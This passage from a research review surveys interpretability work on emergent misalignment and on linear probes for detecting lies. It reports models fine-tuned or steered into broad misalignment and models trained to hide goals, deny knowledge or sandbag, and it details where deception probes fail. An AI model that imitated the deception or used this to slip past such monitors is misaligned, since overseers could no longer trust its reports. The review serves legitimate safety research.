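Scores range from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones. Two random rank-4 subspaces in 5,120 dimensions score $4/5120 = 0.00078$ on average. The persona subspaces of different domains scored 0.513 on average, 657 times the random baseline, and no pair of domains scored below 0.479. Four angles of 45 degrees would give a score of about 0.5, so the subspaces overlap a lot but are far from identical.

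The factor of 657 is less impressive than it sounds, because random directions in so many dimensions barely overlap. Nadaf also made subspaces from prompts that changed the writing style, such as formal versus casual, and from prompts that changed the topic. Across domains, the style subspaces overlapped by 0.801, more than the persona subspaces did, and the topic subspaces overlapped by 0.455, only slightly less than the persona subspaces. Overlap across domains therefore seems common when two system prompts differ in a consistent way.

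The persona structure is mostly separate from style. Nadaf combined the four domains into a shared core of eight directions for each type of contrast. The persona core overlapped with the topic core by 0.097 and with the style core by 0.182, so about 18 percent of what the persona core measures is also style. A different choice of style prompts could change that figure.

### Removing the subspace and adding it

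For the causal tests, Nadaf extracted a separate persona subspace of up to four directions at each of three layers. In one test, Nadaf projected these subspaces out of the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad financial advice, then switched off the projection before testing the model. The results therefore show what the weights had learned without those directions.

Normal fine-tuning produced misaligned answers 27.7 percent of the time. With the persona subspaces projected out, none of 2,100 answers were misaligned, and the rate was 0.024 percent after a second pass through the data. Projecting out random subspaces of the same rank gave a rate of 27.5 percent.

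Another test added a single direction at each of the three layers to the ordinary model, which had never seen the bad advice. The misalignment rate rose with the strength of the push:

| Size of push, relative to typical activations | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0% |
| 15% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 5.6% |
| 25% | 19.8% |
| 30% | 45.4% |

About 98 percent of answers were still coherent at the strongest of these settings. Random directions produced no misalignment at any of these settings. At a push of 50 percent, fewer than 5 percent of answers were coherent.

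One direction per layer is therefore enough to produce misalignment in this model, and removing four per layer is enough to prevent it. But a fine-tuned model may use more directions. When Nadaf projected the subspaces out of a model that was already misaligned, its misalignment rate fell only from 27.9 to 17.7 percent. Either other mechanisms also contribute to the misalignment, or projecting out the subspaces is less effective after training.

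The training result also has a serious limitation. After normal fine-tuning, the model gave reckless advice in 90 percent of its answers to financial questions. After fine-tuning with the subspaces projected out, it gave reckless advice in none of them. The intervention therefore did not separate the broad misalignment from the narrow behavior that the fine-tuning taught. It may have stopped the model from learning to be a bad adviser, or from playing any bad character.

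These explanations are hard to tell apart because Nadaf used the same alignment score for broad misalignment and for reckless financial advice. Anything that makes all answers much more aligned will reduce both. Testing whether the model could still play a villain on request would help, but Nadaf did not run that test on this model.

The random control is also weaker than it looks. It removed the same number of directions, but probably ones the model hardly uses. Removing four heavily used directions might disrupt the learning of bad advice whatever they represent. A fairer control would remove other directions that carry as much of the model's activity as those four.

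It seems unlikely that removing the persona directions worked by altering the model's usual assistant character. The persona directions do overlap with the direction for that character (an average cosine of 0.565), but when Nadaf took out the overlap and repeated the experiment, the misalignment rate was still zero. All of these results come from one model and one fine-tuning method, LoRA.

### What 3.55 counts

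Nadaf also reports a participation ratio of 3.55, compared with 7.12 for a random control. The ratio does not measure how many directions misalignment uses, so this result does not show that there are three or four.

Nadaf took three models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice and found eight directions in which training had changed their weights. Nadaf then estimated how sensitive the original model's predictions are to small changes along each direction. The participation ratio measures how evenly this sensitivity is spread across the eight directions, up to a maximum of 8. The random control has a ratio of 7.12, which is almost even. Among the misalignment directions, a few account for much of the sensitivity, and the most sensitive direction is about 20 times as sensitive as the least.

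Even the least sensitive misalignment direction affects the model's predictions more than the least sensitive random one, and the total sensitivity is almost seven times as high. The low ratio therefore doesn't mean that some misalignment directions have hardly any effect. The result shows that fine-tuning changed the weights in directions that strongly affect the model's predictions. It doesn't show how many directions cause misalignment, and it can't be compared with EMERGE's 1.63, which describes how behavior varies across models.

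It is also unclear how these weight directions relate to the persona subspace. Nadaf treats them as two sides of one structure but did not measure their overlap. Other results suggest the link is not straightforward. Stopping the weights from changing along the persona directions had almost no effect on misalignment (26.6 percent, versus 26.7 percent without the restriction). In the published fine-tuned models, the persona component made up only 0.3 percent of the total weight change.

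So although a few directions in the activations can control misalignment, those directions could still have many causes, and the number of causes is what corresponds to polygenicity.

### Three shared attention heads

Haseeb and Tahir counted attention heads instead of directions. They fine-tuned three copies of the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice, then looked for the heads that push each model toward its misalignment direction. They copied each head's output from the misaligned model into the ordinary one and measured how far the activations at layer 23 moved along that direction. They tested all 368 heads in the earlier layers this way and kept the five with the largest effect for each model.

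Three heads were in the top five for all three models. If each model's five had been drawn at random, the expected number of heads common to all three would have been about 0.001, so the agreement is not chance. It may not be specific to misalignment, though, because the same heads might carry whatever this base model learns from fine-tuning on advice, good or bad. Ranking the heads in a model trained on good advice would help settle this.

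Haseeb and Tahir then ran each misaligned model with the outputs of its top five heads replaced by those from the same heads in the ordinary model. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The last two rows of the table follow from their figures.

| | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers, no change | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
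| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads replaced (average) | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |
| Share of misalignment remaining | 59% | 25% | 27% |
| Share of the shift at layer 23 reproduced by the five heads | 22% | 48% | 52% |

Replacing just five of the model's 576 heads had a large effect, especially in the financial and sports models, but between a quarter and three-fifths of the misalignment remained. The five heads also reproduced at best about half of the shift along the misalignment direction, so other components must contribute the rest. In the medical model, replacing random heads also removed some of the misalignment, and replacing the top five removed only 10.6 percentage points more, with a margin of error from 1.7 to 20.2.

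A head's output can also change because its input has changed. The five heads may be a bottleneck for many small changes in earlier layers, in which case we can infer little about the number of causes from the number of heads. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge this and do not claim to have found a complete circuit or the smallest possible one.

They also moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one misaligned model to another. These outputs restored 59 to 119 percent of the effect that the receiving model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. So the heads have similar effects in all three models, though the test used only nine prompts and relied on answers written in advance.

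### Most of what changes is something else

Fine-tuning also changes much that has little to do with misalignment. Vetter and colleagues compared models trained on bad advice with models trained on good advice in the same domain, which should cancel out changes due to the subject alone. Between 7 and 27 percent of SAE features still shifted. Their smallest dictionaries have 131,000 features, so at least 9,000 changed in every model.

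A small fraction of these features accounted for most of the total shift. The team read the descriptions of the 200 features that had risen most and the 200 that had fallen most, and found that most were unrelated to alignment. They concerned conversation structure, prompt format or particular tokens. The size of a feature's shift also did not predict how much misalignment it caused when the team steered with it.

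The number of components that changed is therefore a poor substitute for the number that cause misalignment. Thousands changed. Vetter and colleagues found 25 effective features, between four and nine in each model, but this doesn't settle how many components cause misalignment because they tested only features whose descriptions looked relevant. They would have missed any feature with a misleading description and any mechanism that needs several features at once.

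Nadaf found a similar gap between change and misalignment without using an SAE. Training on a mixture of bad data from four domains increased the log-probability of a fixed set of misaligned answers by 128 units, while training on a similar mixture of harmless data increased it by 115. Yet the first model gave misaligned answers 26.9 percent of the time, and the second 1.0 percent. Most of the increase in log-probability was therefore unrelated to bad intent, and the additional 13 units accompanied a large difference in behavior.

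### How much depends on the data

*An Emergent Mirage* found that the length of the training answers mattered, though such a superficial detail should not matter much if a small core carries misalignment. The paper fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. The second round of bad advice did not bring the misalignment back, so the model appeared to have become immune.

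But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the immunity disappeared once the lengths matched. A researcher who compared the model's internals before and after its apparent recovery could easily have mistaken components related to answer length for ones that protect against misalignment.

Nadaf replies that this problem affects only the good answers written for *Mirage*'s own experiment. If so, the result undermines the apparent immunity but not emergent misalignment itself. That seems fair, since *Mirage* reproduced the initial misalignment and says its results do not imply that emergent misalignment is absent.

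Turner and colleagues had earlier reported a sharp transition during training, visible as a sudden turn in the direction of a rank-1 adapter. *An Emergent Mirage* found a similar turn around step 200, but it did not coincide with a rise in misalignment. In later rounds, the adapter's direction went back and forth whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. A simple-looking change in the weights may therefore have no clear connection to the model's behavior.

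In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on chemistry answers written by people on a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, as expected, but the most upvoted ones also caused some. Some of the measured misalignment may therefore come from the loss of earlier safety training rather than from a malicious persona.

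### Does narrow training explain the low rank?

The directions and heads might look few because of how researchers train these models. The training data are narrow, and all the examples train much the same behavior. Most of the studies also use LoRA, and we would expect to find one important direction in a model trained with a rank-1 adapter.

LoRA is probably not the whole explanation. Haseeb and Tahir, Vetter and colleagues, and Domingues and colleagues all used rank-32 adapters on many matrices, which could have produced far more complicated changes. Nadaf also tested whether random adapters of the same form would push activations in a common direction. On an index of how closely the models' shifts agree, random adapters scored 0.11 and the three misaligned models scored 0.90, so the adapters' low rank can't account for the misaligned models' agreement.

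Narrow data are harder to rule out as an explanation. Zhang and colleagues measured how fine-tuning changed the activations on prompts, before the model had written any answer. The directions of change for training prompts and unrelated test prompts had moderate to high overlap. Fine-tuning may therefore change a model's activations in much the same way on almost any input, and training on any consistent behavior could produce a few dominant directions. A random adapter can't test this because it hasn't learned any behavior. Models trained on a consistent but harmless behavior would be a better control.

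The best evidence that low rank is more than a side effect of fine-tuning is that Nadaf produced misalignment without fine-tuning. The model already had directions that could make it misaligned, and Nadaf found them without using LoRA or bad advice. But style contrasts have similarly low rank to persona contrasts. Stable rank, another estimate of how many directions matter, was 2.0 to 2.3 for the persona differences in each domain and 2.2 to 2.5 for the style differences. If the contrast for formal writing has about as low a rank as the one for recklessness, low rank may just result from subtracting activations under two contrasting prompts.

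The evidence supports the claim that a few existing directions are enough to make a model broadly misaligned. It doesn't show that misalignment is simple in models that acquire it in other ways, such as through long training on many tasks with conflicting rewards. Even ordinary full fine-tuning can give different results from LoRA, as Drake and Eberstadt found with insecure code. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that misalignment can return after researchers suppress a small set of latents, which suggests that models have other ways of producing it.

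### One core and several kinds of misbehavior

A small core is compatible with varied behavior, but it can't explain all of the variety. Suppose each model has a core of strength $c$, and that behavior $b$ responds to it with sensitivity $\lambda_b$:

$$\Delta_b = \lambda_b\, c + \varepsilon_b.$$

Here $\varepsilon_b$ stands for everything else that affects the behavior. A single core would make all eight behaviors rise together, as EMERGE's first component does. But if the core were the only cause, two models with the same overall rate would also have the same profile. Most of the pairs that Domingues and colleagues compared had different profiles.

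Some of the extra variation comes from the questions. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's activations on a question *before* fine-tuning predicted between 20 and 50 percent of the variance in how misaligned its answers were afterward. The same core could therefore have a strong effect on one question and almost none on another, without any additional misalignment components.

Other variation seems to come from separate features. For the same prompt, one of the three strongest features that Vetter and colleagues found in Gemma 2 9B produced fantasies of world domination, another produced rigid rules about gender, and the third produced calls for mass mobilization. Most of the effective features involved a desire for power and control, so these three could be versions of one underlying trait, but they were not interchangeable.

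Deception is the behavior most likely to need a component of its own. It dominates EMERGE's second component and accounts for 63 percent of the largest differences between models with similar overall rates. In Gemma-4-31B, fine-tuning raised deception by 0.425 and none of the other seven behaviors by more than 0.066. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the toxic persona latent did not increase deception about tools.

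Measurement problems may also explain why deception and help with CBRN weapons stray most from the other behaviors. These are the two behaviors on which EMERGE's AI judges agreed least with a human annotator. On deception, the judges' agreement scores were 0.44 and 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, though these scores are based on a few dozen answers at most. The models also gave deceptive answers 40 to 70 percent of the time before any fine-tuning, so Gemma-4-31B's large shift corresponds to a rise of only about 12 percentage points.

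An experiment that combined the two kinds of count could distinguish these explanations. Nadaf projected out a persona subspace but measured only overall misalignment. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviors but did not examine the models' internal features. If projecting the persona subspace out of EMERGE's fine-tuned models reduced the other behaviors but left deception high, deception would have a separate cause.

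## Whether one deception probe works across kinds of lying

In EMERGE's fine-tuned models, deception often changed when other kinds of misbehavior did not. It may therefore have its own causes, but those causes could still be simple. If deception had a single internal signature, a probe trained on one kind of lie, such as hiding an insider trade, should also detect others, such as denying knowledge of a user's gender.

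### From blue whales to insider trading

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) got an encouraging result from very simple training data, described in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026). They present the same factual statement as the model's own response twice, once after a system prompt to act like an honest person and once after a prompt to act like a deceptive one. A linear probe learns to tell from the activations which prompt the model received. They leave out the last five tokens of each statement, so the text might stop at "The blue whale is the", and because it isn't yet true or false, the probe has to rely on the effect of the instruction.

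They then tested the probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in much richer scenarios, including one where the model concealed insider trading and another where it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999 but gives two reasons for caution. The probe partly responded to scenarios about deception, even when the model wasn't deceiving anyone. The deception was also visible in the transcript or the model's written reasoning, so a careful reader could have caught it without a probe.

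Cooney and colleagues later found an error in the code that set the probe's threshold. The original paper reported that the probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers while flagging 1 percent of honest ones. With the error corrected, it caught 73.2 percent. The error should not affect the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

### Where the probes failed

Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) built Liars' Bench to test detectors on a wider range of lies. It contains 72,863 lies and honest answers written by four open-weight models (Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Mistral Small 3.1 and Gemma 3 27B). The answers fall into seven datasets, two of which come from models fine-tuned to lie. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts the answer the model consistently gives when nothing pushes it to lie.

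Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, give the benchmark's AUROCs for an instruction-pair probe at layer 20 of Llama. They also trained a probe by the same recipe at the model's middle layer, 40:

| What the model lies about | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, to win a game of persuasion | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Facts, when encouraged to lie | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Its own insider trading | 0.93 | 0.34 |
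| The answer to a hazardous question | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.45 | 0.52 |

The probe looks like a general lie detector in the first two rows, but not in the rest. Moving to the middle layer nearly reverses two results. The probe now ranks false denials of hazardous knowledge correctly but ranks honest answers about insider trading as more deceptive than the lies. This should not happen if both layers contained one deception direction and the probe had found it.

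A probe can also rank lies above honest answers and still fail to detect them. The benchmark sets its threshold so that a probe flags 1 percent of answers to ordinary instructions. At that threshold, the layer-40 probe caught none of the 139 lies about hazardous knowledge, despite its AUROC of 0.94. The lies scored higher than honest answers to similar questions, but not high enough to be distinguished from answers to ordinary instructions.

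The activations do contain the information that probes trained on other kinds of lie miss. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on half of each dataset and tested them on the other half. In Mistral Small 3.1, these probes reached 0.94 to 0.95 on denials of hazardous knowledge and 1.00 on the user's gender.

### What a score below chance means

An AUROC of 0.12 means that the probe's scores are closely related to the lies but point the wrong way, since reversing them would give 0.88. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the choice of training examples can produce such a reversal, so the reversal alone does not establish that the model has learned to hide the truth.

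Jayabahu uses a small game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, $t$, which is 0 or 1. If the user is an ally, the model should report the bit, and if the user is a rival, it should report the opposite. The prescribed answer $a$ is therefore

$$a = t \ \text{ for an ally}, \qquad a = 1 - t \ \text{ for a rival}.$$

Suppose someone trains a truth probe using only conversations with allies. Each example's label is the same whether it stands for the true bit or the prescribed answer, so training a truth probe and training a prescribed-answer probe are the same calculation and produce the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

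The difference appears when the probe is scored on conversations with rivals. As a truth detector, its AUROC is the chance that a random trial with $t = 1$ gets a higher score $s$ than a random trial with $t = 0$. As a detector of the prescribed answer, its positive cases are the trials with $a = 1$, which are exactly the trials with $t = 0$. Counting ties as half,

$$\text{AUROC}_{a} = P(s_{t=0} > s_{t=1}) = 1 - P(s_{t=1} > s_{t=0}) = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{t}.$$

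For example, suppose two rival trials with a true bit of 1 score 0.2 and 0.6, and two with a true bit of 0 score 0.5 and 0.9. Of the four ways to pair a 1 trial with a 0 trial, the 1 trial scores higher in only one, so the AUROC for the truth is 0.25. The prescribed answer is the opposite bit, so its AUROC is 0.75, and a low AUROC for the truth always means a high one for what the model was supposed to say.

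Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals on every trial. At the final layer, probes trained only on trials with allies scored 0.006 as truth detectors, averaged over three training runs. Probes trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score did not mean that the model had stopped representing the truth. These probes had about twice as many examples, so the improvement may not come entirely from including trials where the truth and the model's answer differ. They also needed labeled examples of the model lying, which nobody would have for a model that has never been caught.

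The equation doesn't predict which result a particular probe will give. In a Mistral-7B model that gave all rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, the ally-only probe scored 0.969 for the truth. The prompt states the bit, so the successful probes might be reading a retained copy of the prompt. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The probe trained on both groups scored at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. This is evidence against simple copying, but no model in that version lied reliably.

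Researchers who retrain a probe for each model or prompt could also mistake a difference between probes for a difference between the models or prompts. Jayabahu tried 14 variants of a system prompt on Llama-3.1-8B without changing its weights. Probes retrained for each variant had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a fixed probe trained on a separate reference prompt stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. On one variant, both probes were perfect with allies, but with rivals the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986.

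Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing caused the failures on Liars' Bench, but instruction-pair probes have a related weakness. Their labels record which instruction the model received, and if the model always obeys, "told to lie" and "lied" are the same label. In one control, Jayabahu inserted responses that could not be lies because they stated no value for the bit, and the probes still distinguished the two instructions.

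### Two thousand probes

If these probes learn to recognize an instruction, its wording should matter a lot. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B-IT, varying the pair of system prompts, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens. Some prompt pairs each targeted one of 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffs, hoaxes and concealment, while others reworded the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty.

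The prompts explained 70.6 percent of the variance in the probes' performance, compared with 2.7 percent for the layer, 2.5 percent for the facts and 0.6 percent for the choice of tokens. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the prompts explained 71.0 percent. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect the intent to deceive rather than the content of a lie. But the prompts are the only difference between the two classes of training data, so the probes may learn whatever contrast the prompts provide.

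They then compared three ways to choose a probe for ten deception datasets:

| Choice of probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard prompts | 0.689 |
| The best single probe for all datasets | 0.721 |
| The best deception-specific probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The last figure overstates the gain because the team used each dataset's own answers to pick its best probe, which favors probes that scored well partly by luck. Two checks suggest that part of the gain is real. The probe that scored best on half of a dataset also scored best on the other half 45 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent expected by chance. The team also generated new examples of each of the 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the kinds, compared with about 3 expected by chance, and it beat the standard probe for 12.

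In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asks whether the company knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies correctly classified it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may respond when a model departs from what its role calls for. The standard probe also flagged a lot of harmless fiction.

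The scores of the 16 deception probes fell into four groups. One group contained probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies, and its scores had an average correlation of 0.85. Only the counterfeiting probe was in a group of its own. Probes for seven harmless behaviors, such as joking and role play, formed a fifth group. The deception probes seem to detect a few shared signals rather than a separate signal for each kind of deception.

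### General and specific directions can coexist

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can have both a general truth direction and many specific ones. They wrote true and false statements of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical claims. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four.

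The same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. To collect these, the team asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and preferred another answer. The team counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie.

The probes also did poorly on a dataset in which the user tells the model to be dishonest. The team counts true statements in this dataset as lies because they violate the user's expectation. This failure matters less because, under the usual definition, a speaker isn't lying when they state something true and believe it. A good lie detector should therefore fail that test.

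A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions exist even when a probe trained on one dataset fails to find them. But they acknowledge that such a probe could be combining separate signatures of different kinds of lie, rather than detecting something the lies share. For example, suppose factual falsehoods move activations by 1 along the first axis, and sycophantic lies move them by 1 along the second. A probe that adds the two coordinates would detect both.

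Leaving one kind of lie out of training is a harder test. Al Zami and colleagues found that, in Llama, probes trained on one dataset averaged an AUROC of 0.732 on the others, while probes trained on five datasets averaged 0.850 on the sixth. Without the denials of hazardous knowledge, the averages were 0.758 and 0.915. A probe that only combined unrelated signatures should not do much better on a kind of lie missing from its training data, so the lies probably share something, although the larger training sets may also have helped.

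Ying and colleagues found directions ranging from general to specific. They removed the directions that worked for every dataset, then found others that were accurate on one dataset and close to chance on the rest. In another experiment, they erased the information that predicted one type of truth and retrained the probes. The retrained probes still worked on their own data and transferred to some other types, but failed on the rest. The team estimates that most of the shared structure is common to three to six types.

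Their work also helps to explain why counting directions is difficult. Researchers often compare two probes by the angle between them, and treat a wide angle as evidence of separate signatures. But activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a disagreement along a direction in which they hardly vary makes no practical difference. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by $\Sigma$, the covariance of the test activations:

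$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

Two invented probes, $w_A = (1, 3)$ and $w_B = (1, -3)$, have an ordinary cosine of $(1 - 9)/10 = -0.8$, so they seem almost opposite. If the data's variance is 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the weighted cosine is $(100 - 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83$, and the probes give similar scores on that data. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98 percent of the variance in how well a probe transferred, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine.

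The number of signatures may also depend on a model's training. Probes trained on the other types of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama 70B, but only 0.62 in the chat version. Chat training seems to make the model's internal representation of sycophantic lies less like that of other falsehoods.

### More flexible probes and better subspaces

Moustafa and colleagues tested whether linear probes fail to transfer because they are too simple. They trained linear probes and several alternatives on outright fabrications, then compared them on four Liars' Bench datasets. In Mistral Small 3.1, the linear probe averaged 0.47 over the datasets and two depths. A probe restricted to a two-dimensional subspace averaged 0.48, and a nonlinear probe that also used products of activations averaged 0.42.

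Almost every method scored between 0.12 and 0.19 on denials of hazardous knowledge. In Gemma 2 27B, probes on sparse autoencoder latents did about as well as probes on the original activations, or slightly worse. Training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was not the best choice for any dataset. But the team used only 1,000 examples from its collection of such lies, which is little data for a flexible probe, so these results reflect the training data more than the limits of nonlinear probes.

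Yoo and Skapars (2026) found in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* that restricting a probe to the right subspace can greatly improve its performance on new kinds of deception. They trained probes on role-playing scenarios in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on insider trading and deliberate underperformance. To build the subspace, they started with 100 principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most, and selected one at a time those that most improved performance on the new dataset. They still trained the probe's weights only on the role-playing data.

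| Probe | Reporting an insider trade | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role play, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role play, best components | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new dataset | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Between 8 and 15 components nearly matched a probe trained on the new dataset. Finding them required labeled answers from that dataset, so the third row is a ceiling rather than a usable method. For the second row, a language model read the examples at each end of a component and judged whether the contrast would carry over to new situations. This method used no labels from the new datasets and closed 78 percent of the gap to the ceiling for insider trading and 25 percent for underperformance.

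The original probe relied most on components that didn't transfer, so some failures come from training rather than from a lack of shared structure. But the search chose mostly different components for each of three new datasets. The lists had 13, 7 and 14 components, and only five components appeared on more than one list. Random lists of those lengths would share three or four on average. This gives little support to a single transferable deception subspace, although the overlap could also be low because different sets of components work equally well.

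### Playing a liar and knowing the answer

Persona directions can be found without training on any particular kind of lie. Al Zami and colleagues had models play deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and honest ones, such as a fact checker and a whistleblower. To get the direction, they averaged the activations for each character and subtracted the honest group's average from the deceptive group's. They also added ten characters, including four who pretend not to know things and three who honestly don't know.

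The resulting direction transferred better than probes trained on a single dataset in three of the four models:

| Model | Persona direction, compared with a single-dataset probe |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.184 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.175 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | +0.094 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −0.106 |

In Qwen, the persona direction did worse than the probes even after the team rewrote the instructions so that the model fully played its roles 69 percent of the time instead of 28 percent. Qwen's failure to stay in character had at first seemed to explain the poor result.

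The direction also may not represent deception. When the denials of hazardous knowledge were left out, a direction made in Llama from flatterers and blunt critics, with no deceptive characters, transferred slightly better than the deception direction (0.936 against 0.917).

Those denials are the most informative test. In Llama, 125 of the 139 lies deny knowing an answer, while most of the honest answers claim to know it, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge is enough for an AUROC of 0.916 without looking inside the model. Al Zami and colleagues removed this shortcut by keeping only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," which left 78 false denials and 112 honest ones. The persona direction scored 0.721 on these, but some random directions did as well. The middle 95 percent of 1,000 random directions reached up to 0.733.

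The team then built a separate knowledge direction. They asked 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as private details about real places, and put the same denial into the model's mouth each time. Subtracting one average activation from the other gives a direction for knowing the answer. The next table compares it with the persona direction on identically worded denials:

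| Model | Persona direction | Knowledge direction | Upper limit for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral | 0.760 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction clearly beat random directions in Llama and Mistral, beat them narrowly in Qwen, and did not beat them in Gemma. For Gemma, the team had only 34 lies, and the replies had only their opening sentence in common. The false and honest denials also answered different questions, so the direction might respond to the questions rather than the model's knowledge. An ordinary trained probe did about as well in Llama (0.779).

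Even a perfect knowledge direction could not detect lies in general, because the knowledge is also present when a model answers honestly. Knowledge separates lies from honest answers here only because every reply is a denial. On models fine-tuned to hide the user's gender, where every reply is also a denial, the knowledge direction scored 0.861 in Llama but 0.440 in Mistral.

Adding the persona and knowledge directions gave an average transfer of 0.922 in Llama, no clear improvement on the persona direction's 0.916. At a threshold that flagged 1 percent of honest answers, the persona direction caught 47 percent of lies and the combination caught 38 percent. In an outside competition that used models fine-tuned or prompted to lie, the combination would have ranked 16th of 30, and an ordinary trained probe would have ranked fifth.

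### Training on many kinds of falsehood

The best evidence for a broadly useful probe comes from probes trained on much more varied data. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, including deception games, pressure to lie and misreported tool results. Half of the transcripts are honest. In the other half, the assistant makes a false statement, usually one that contradicts something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact. They then tested whether probes trained on these visible falsehoods would detect lies that no reader could identify from the transcript.

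In one test, the team found questions that a model answered the same way all ten times, then added a hint that pushed it to another answer. In a second test, models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions, and a judge model picked out the clearly false and clearly truthful answers. All four types of probe reached at least 0.98 on the political falsehoods in every model but the smallest.

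The third test used eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The probes had to distinguish false denials of a model's real goal from honest denials of goals it didn't have. The test included only the clearest cases, in which the model's written reasoning confirmed whether it was lying. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two that concealed the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that secretly underperformed in mathematics but may not have believed it was doing so.

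Cooney and colleagues had obtained much weaker results on their own models with probes trained on narrower data. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, with 0.5 being chance. The median for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' type of probe fell from 0.85 on models prompted to lie to 0.52 on models trained to lie. The median for a probe trained on answers to "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Part of the problem was the threshold, since both probes still had a median AUROC of 0.75, and AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold.

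Varied training data seem to matter more than a complicated probe. In most of the larger models that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested for sabotage, linear probes scored within 0.05 of much more elaborate ones. In Kimi K3, however, the linear probe scored 0.89 and the two best alternatives scored 0.98. Performance was still improving when the team ran out of training data, which would be surprising if the probes only had to find one obvious direction.

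Before taking a reading with these probes, the team adds a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compares the activations after "Yes" with those after "No". The question may prompt the model to compare what it said with what it believes, and the probe may detect the result. In that case, a signature shared by many lies could appear after the question but not while the model is lying. Using the model's own preference for "Yes" or "No" to detect lies gave a median AUROC of 0.913 on the hidden-goal models, about the same as the best probe's 0.908.

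But a follow-up question isn't enough without suitable training. Liars' Bench also tested a probe that reads the activations after such a question, and the probe failed on the denials of hazardous knowledge.

### One signature, a few, or one for each kind of lie

Different kinds of lying are unlikely to share a single simple signature. Probes have ranked insider-trading lies correctly at one layer and backward at another, and have done well on factual falsehoods but hardly better than chance on sycophantic ones. A probe that had found a shared signature should not give such uneven results. Aliasing shows that a bad probe score doesn't rule out a general signature, but researchers who looked for one with better methods mostly found several overlapping directions.

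A few partly shared signatures fit the evidence better than a single signature for all lies or a separate one for each kind. Separate signatures wouldn't explain why probes transfer among five types of truth, why 16 deception prompts produce only four groups of scores, or why training a probe on several kinds of lie helps it detect a new one.

Many of the shared signals may not be specific to lying. They could represent an instruction to deceive, a role, the wording of a denial or knowledge of the answer. Each of these often accompanies a lie but can also occur without one, so a probe that relies on them will fail on lies that come with a different combination. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun et al., 2026) offers a little related evidence, though the model was giving advice on moral dilemmas rather than lying. In Gemma 3 12B, the internal states that led the model to recommend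 deception were less alike (average similarity 0.88) than those that led it to recommend honesty (0.94).

### Compared with reading the text

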